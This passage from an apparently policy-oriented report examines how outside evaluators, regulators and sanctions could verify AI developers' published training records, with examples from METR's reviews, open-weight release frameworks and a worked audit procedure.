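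A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the full version, and the company refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

The best evidence that such access is useful comes from a second review. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR could read the private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

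The difference mattered because two was an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. No outsider could have caught this from the public report, because its wording was defensible on its own. A developer's description of its reward functions could likewise give a wrong overall impression even if every sentence were accurate.

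#### Disputes over access and independence

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the company's pilot programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but was glad OpenAI was running the pilot at all, since nobody had forced it to.

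In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the scope. They know about the dispute partly because Apollo had insisted on a clause letting it explain the limits of its work in public, which seems worth copying.

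Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Some of the staff also have close social ties to people at AI companies, and an accountant with similar ties might have to decline the job.

The last objection is the most serious. Unlike a bank, Anthropic can send its examiners home, so the comparison with banking makes the arrangement look better than it is. The ties are also a real concern, although METR published a finding that was awkward for its host and has other sources of money. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million over six months.

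A regulator could give evaluators the authority they lack. METR already gives technical help to the European AI Office, which can demand documents but has few people to read them. If the Office appointed the evaluators, a company could not dismiss them for asking about its reward functions.

### What would differ for an open model

Most of the agreements' terms suit companies that keep their models on their own servers. If a developer publishes the weights, outsiders can already run their own behavioural tests, so an evaluator inside the company should spend its time on what the download leaves out: the preference data, labelling instructions, reward code and intermediate checkpoints.

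Timing also matters more for open-weight models. Anthropic can change Claude after an evaluator finds a problem, but the developer of an open-weight model has to hear about it before release. METR's review of the methods OpenAI used to test gpt-oss for dangerous abilities is a small precedent for outside advice. METR made recommendations, and its summary, published in October 2025, covers OpenAI's response to them. The review is not a precedent for checking a training record, because it concerned tests of what the model could do if misused.

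Fully open projects hardly need a placed evaluator, because anyone can inspect Olmo's data from home. They do need somebody to take the trouble.

The method would also take a lot of work to apply widely. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. At that rate, covering all 126 entries on the AI Accountability Lab's lists of published and missing training summaries would take about 75 person-years. Regulators will therefore have to reserve deep access for the most important models and check a sample of the rest.

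### Sanctions, and which ones anyone has used

| Sanction | Who can impose it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | The European Commission, or a court at the request of a US state | None under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by early December 2026 |
| Loss of the AI Act's open-source exemption | The European Commission | No public decision |
| Loss of an openness label | A certifier | None, since the Open Source Initiative certifies no models |
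| Exclusion from public purchasing or use | Governments | Australia and several US states barred DeepSeek from official devices in 2025, citing security |
| Removal from a hosting site | Hugging Face and similar sites | Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan in 2022 because of the harm it might do |
| Legal action over a false claim | Consumer agencies and competitors | Used for a photo app and for ordinary software |

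There appears to be no public case of an open model's developer being punished for a false or missing training record. The sanctions that governments and hosts have imposed concerned security or harmful content. GPT-4chan's creator, for example, was open about training it on an internet forum notorious for abuse.

The closest precedent is the US Federal Trade Commission's case against Everalbum, a photo storage company. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos. In 2021 the company had to delete the models it had developed with those photos. Deletion is a severe penalty when a model is private, but it would achieve much less after a developer had published the weights.

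A false "open source" label could also break the law. In 2022, a US appeals court upheld an order against companies that had advertised a database program as free and open source. They had removed a restriction from its licence without the right to do so, and a competitor, Neo4j, sued for false advertising. A developer that released Olmo-style documentation might try the same argument against a rival that called a bare set of weights open source. That case would be harder to win, because the meaning of "open source" is settled for software but still disputed for AI, and the dispute could well decide the case in the rival's favour.

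Fines work only if the developer expects to get caught. Its expected penalty is:

expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

A small company that faces the AI Act's €15 million maximum fine and sees a 5% chance of its false summary being discovered has an expected penalty of €750,000, which is probably less than the cost of defending one copyright case. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum rises to €300 million and the expected penalty to €15 million. Raising the chance of detection from 5% to 50% would deter both companies as much as making the fines ten times larger, and would be fairer to companies that made an honest mistake.

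Losing the exemption could matter more to some developers than a fine, because without it they would have to prepare the private documentation. Exclusion from public purchasing affects only companies that want government customers, and a volunteer project may not have any.

### Copies, modified versions and foreign developers

A sanction against the original developer of an open model does not remove the copies other people have downloaded. In August 2024, Runway deleted its page for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, and other people uploaded the model again. The same could happen if a regulator ordered a developer to withdraw a model.

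Modified versions of a model are even harder to verify, because the original record no longer describes them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted soon after the US government's 2023 order on AI that transparency about later changes depends on the people who make them, and that those with bad intentions will not disclose what they changed.

According to the same analysis, a few large companies develop many of the popular base models, and much of the sharing happens on a few sites. A regulator could therefore still cover much of what people use by checking those companies' records and asking the sites to show which model each new version came from.

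Foreign developers can decline to cooperate. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The order affected the chatbot, but people could still download the weights from other sites. If a developer has no European office or customers, regulators in practice have to put pressure on the sites that host its models and the businesses that use them.

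Volunteers may want to comply but lack the time. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses this problem in software by giving organisations that support open-source projects lighter security duties and exempting them from fines. A similar category for AI could let a university or foundation keep the records for a volunteer project. The category would need limits on size and commercial ties, or companies would set up foundations to avoid the rules.

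### How the 2026 framework divides responsibility

In November 2026, two Chinese organisations made a serious attempt to assign these duties: Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers only models near the frontier in areas where they could do serious harm. It is voluntary and has no penalties.

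| Party | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Original developer | Filter dangerous training data, test what a skilled attacker could make the model do, choose how to release it and document it |
| Adapter, who modifies the model | Run internal risk controls suited to the changes |
| Hosting site | Make documents easy to find, control access where necessary and monitor what it can |
| Deployer, who offers the model to users | Run its own controls and adopt fixes from the developer |

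Tse and colleagues put most of the burden on the developer before release, because it still controls the model then. They say the developer should test the model with the changes an attacker might make, since people can undo safety training with a few harmful examples. Even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken that training by accident. They therefore want lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones.

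One proposal sorts releases into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model with ordinary documentation and monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs a restricted or gradual release, and a red-zone model should stay unpublished until the developer has reassessed it. The proposal cites Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of gradual release. The company let selected security partners test the model first, then opened wider access through an API, and published the weights last. The delay between those steps would be a natural time to check a training record.

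The framework does not settle who is responsible when somebody modifies a model for harmful purposes. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and note that use restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions. The gap is unsurprising, since a developer of open weights helped write the framework, but nobody else has a convincing general answer either.

Responsibility for training records is easier to assign. A developer can reasonably be responsible for the truth of its own account without being responsible for everything others do with the weights. Anyone who adapts the model would be responsible only for an account of their changes. This division would show who trained what, though it would not decide who pays for an injury. The framework calls for model cards, technical reports and test data, but does not call for developers to publish reward functions or labelling instructions.

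### What disclosure costs developers

Copyright is probably the most expensive risk. The authors who sued Meta in July 2023 relied on its first Llama paper, which had named a dataset containing pirated books. The Llama 2 paper came out later that month without a list of data sources. The two events were too close together to show that the lawsuit caused the change, but other companies could conclude that naming their sources might help people sue them. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

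The harm developers face after disclosure is a weak reason for secrecy, because much of it comes from what they did rather than from disclosing it. It is a better reason to protect developers who disclose lawful but disputed uses.

Protecting trade secrets is a more sympathetic reason for withholding information, because a good reward function can take months of experiments to develop and a competitor could copy it in an afternoon. Anthropic also argues that its redactions keep other companies from speeding up, which would benefit the public if faster development is dangerous. This argument is hard to test because the evidence is in the redacted passages. It applies less to a developer that has already published its weights, because competitors can train on the model's answers.

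Personal data is easier to handle. A company that trained on users' conversations can publish how many it used, how it chose them and what the labellers looked for. An auditor can read a sample on the company's premises without taking a copy.

Misuse is the risk that people most often overstate for open-weight models, since anyone with the weights can already train the refusals away. Tse and colleagues cite research in which the safety-trained model itself produced the harmful examples needed to do this. Some details should still stay private. For example, if a developer removed papers because they explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, publishing a list of them would help people who want to cause harm find them.

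Having to report risks can also discourage developers from looking for them, a concern METR raised in a 2025 note that PulseAugur summarises. Requiring developers to list known failures in a model's training could have the same effect. A rule would therefore have to require certain tests as well as the publication of results.

#### Giving sensitive records to a trusted body

METR's note suggests disclosing some information only to governments, researchers or trusted intermediaries. This is a sensible compromise for reward code and labelling instructions. The case of Anthropic's two reports shows that a reader with private access can catch a misleading public statement.

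But the trusted body becomes a target. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to some unreleased models only by codenames. Attackers still stole one of its access keys in March 2026, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses. A central archive of every developer's reward functions would attract far more capable attackers. The records could instead stay with the developer, if the checker could inspect them at any time and detect changes.

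The public also has to trust a conclusion it can't check. As a good minimum, the trusted body would mark each statement in the public record as confirmed, contradicted or impossible to check. Readers would then know which parts to rely on, even without seeing the evidence.

### A worked procedure

No government runs the following procedure. It is a construction from parts that already exist separately, and the deadlines are only illustrative.

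1. **Filing before release.** Thirty days before publishing the weights, the developer submits a record through an online form on a central website. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, recommend such a site for the EU's training summaries, because people have trouble finding them. A fully open project could submit links to its data and code and skip the wait.
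2. **Public and confidential records.** The public record contains the intended behaviour, a data summary, the purpose and weighting of each reward, and known failures. The confidential one contains the labelling instructions, reward code, settings and reasons for decisions. The developer keeps the confidential files but publishes a hash of each, so it can't replace one later without anyone noticing.
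3. **Sample checks.** A regulator, or an evaluator it appoints, always inspects the reward settings and labelling instructions. It then draws other files at random.
4. **Public complaints.** Anyone can report a missing or doubtful statement, anonymously if they wish. The regulator has ten days to reject the complaint with reasons or send it to the developer, which has 14 days to reply.
5. **Correction.** If the record is wrong, the developer has another 14 days to publish a dated correction. The old version stays online, and hosting sites put a notice on the model's page and on those of versions derived from it.
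6. **Penalty.** A developer that corrects an honest mistake in time pays nothing. One that ignores the deadline loses its open-source exemption and then faces a fine. A deliberately false record leads straight to a fine.

The sample can be fairly small. If 5% of the files are wrong and the checker draws 60, the chance of missing every wrong one is about 0.95⁶⁰, or a little under 5%. If only 1% are wrong, the checker would need about 300 files for the same confidence. At an hour per file, 60 files take about eight working days. Checking 60 files for each of the 126 entries on the AI Accountability Lab's lists would take under five person-years, compared with 75 person-years for reviews as long as METR's.

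Sampling is bad at finding a single well-placed lie, so the complaint route matters. For example, a company could weight correctness and pleasing the user equally in the reward, publicly claim that it gave correctness 80% and pleasing the user 20%, and submit a false settings file to match the claim.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −30 | The company files both records and publishes the hashes |
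| −15 | The checker finds that the settings file agrees with the public record, and sees nothing wrong in 60 other files |
| 0 | The company publishes the weights |
| 45 | A researcher complains that the model agrees with users' false statements, and attaches tests that anyone can repeat |
| 55 | The regulator sends the complaint to the company |
| 69 | The company denies it, so the regulator demands the original training logs |
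| 90 | The logs show equal weighting, and the hash shows that the company filed the false settings before release |
| 104 | The company must publish a correction, and the regulator begins proceedings for a fine |

The researcher's tests could not have revealed the weighting, but they gave the regulator a reason to ask for the logs. A company that also forged its logs might escape detection unless an engineer reported the forgery or the company had used a tamper-resistant method to record training.

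By day 104, thousands of people may have downloaded the model. The correction tells them what they downloaded and lets them decide whether to retrain it or stop using it. If the developer is abroad and ignores the fine, hosts can still show the notice and public buyers can still refuse the model. Someone who uploads weights anonymously to a file-sharing network would escape nearly all of these measures, although businesses would have good reason to avoid a model with no record.
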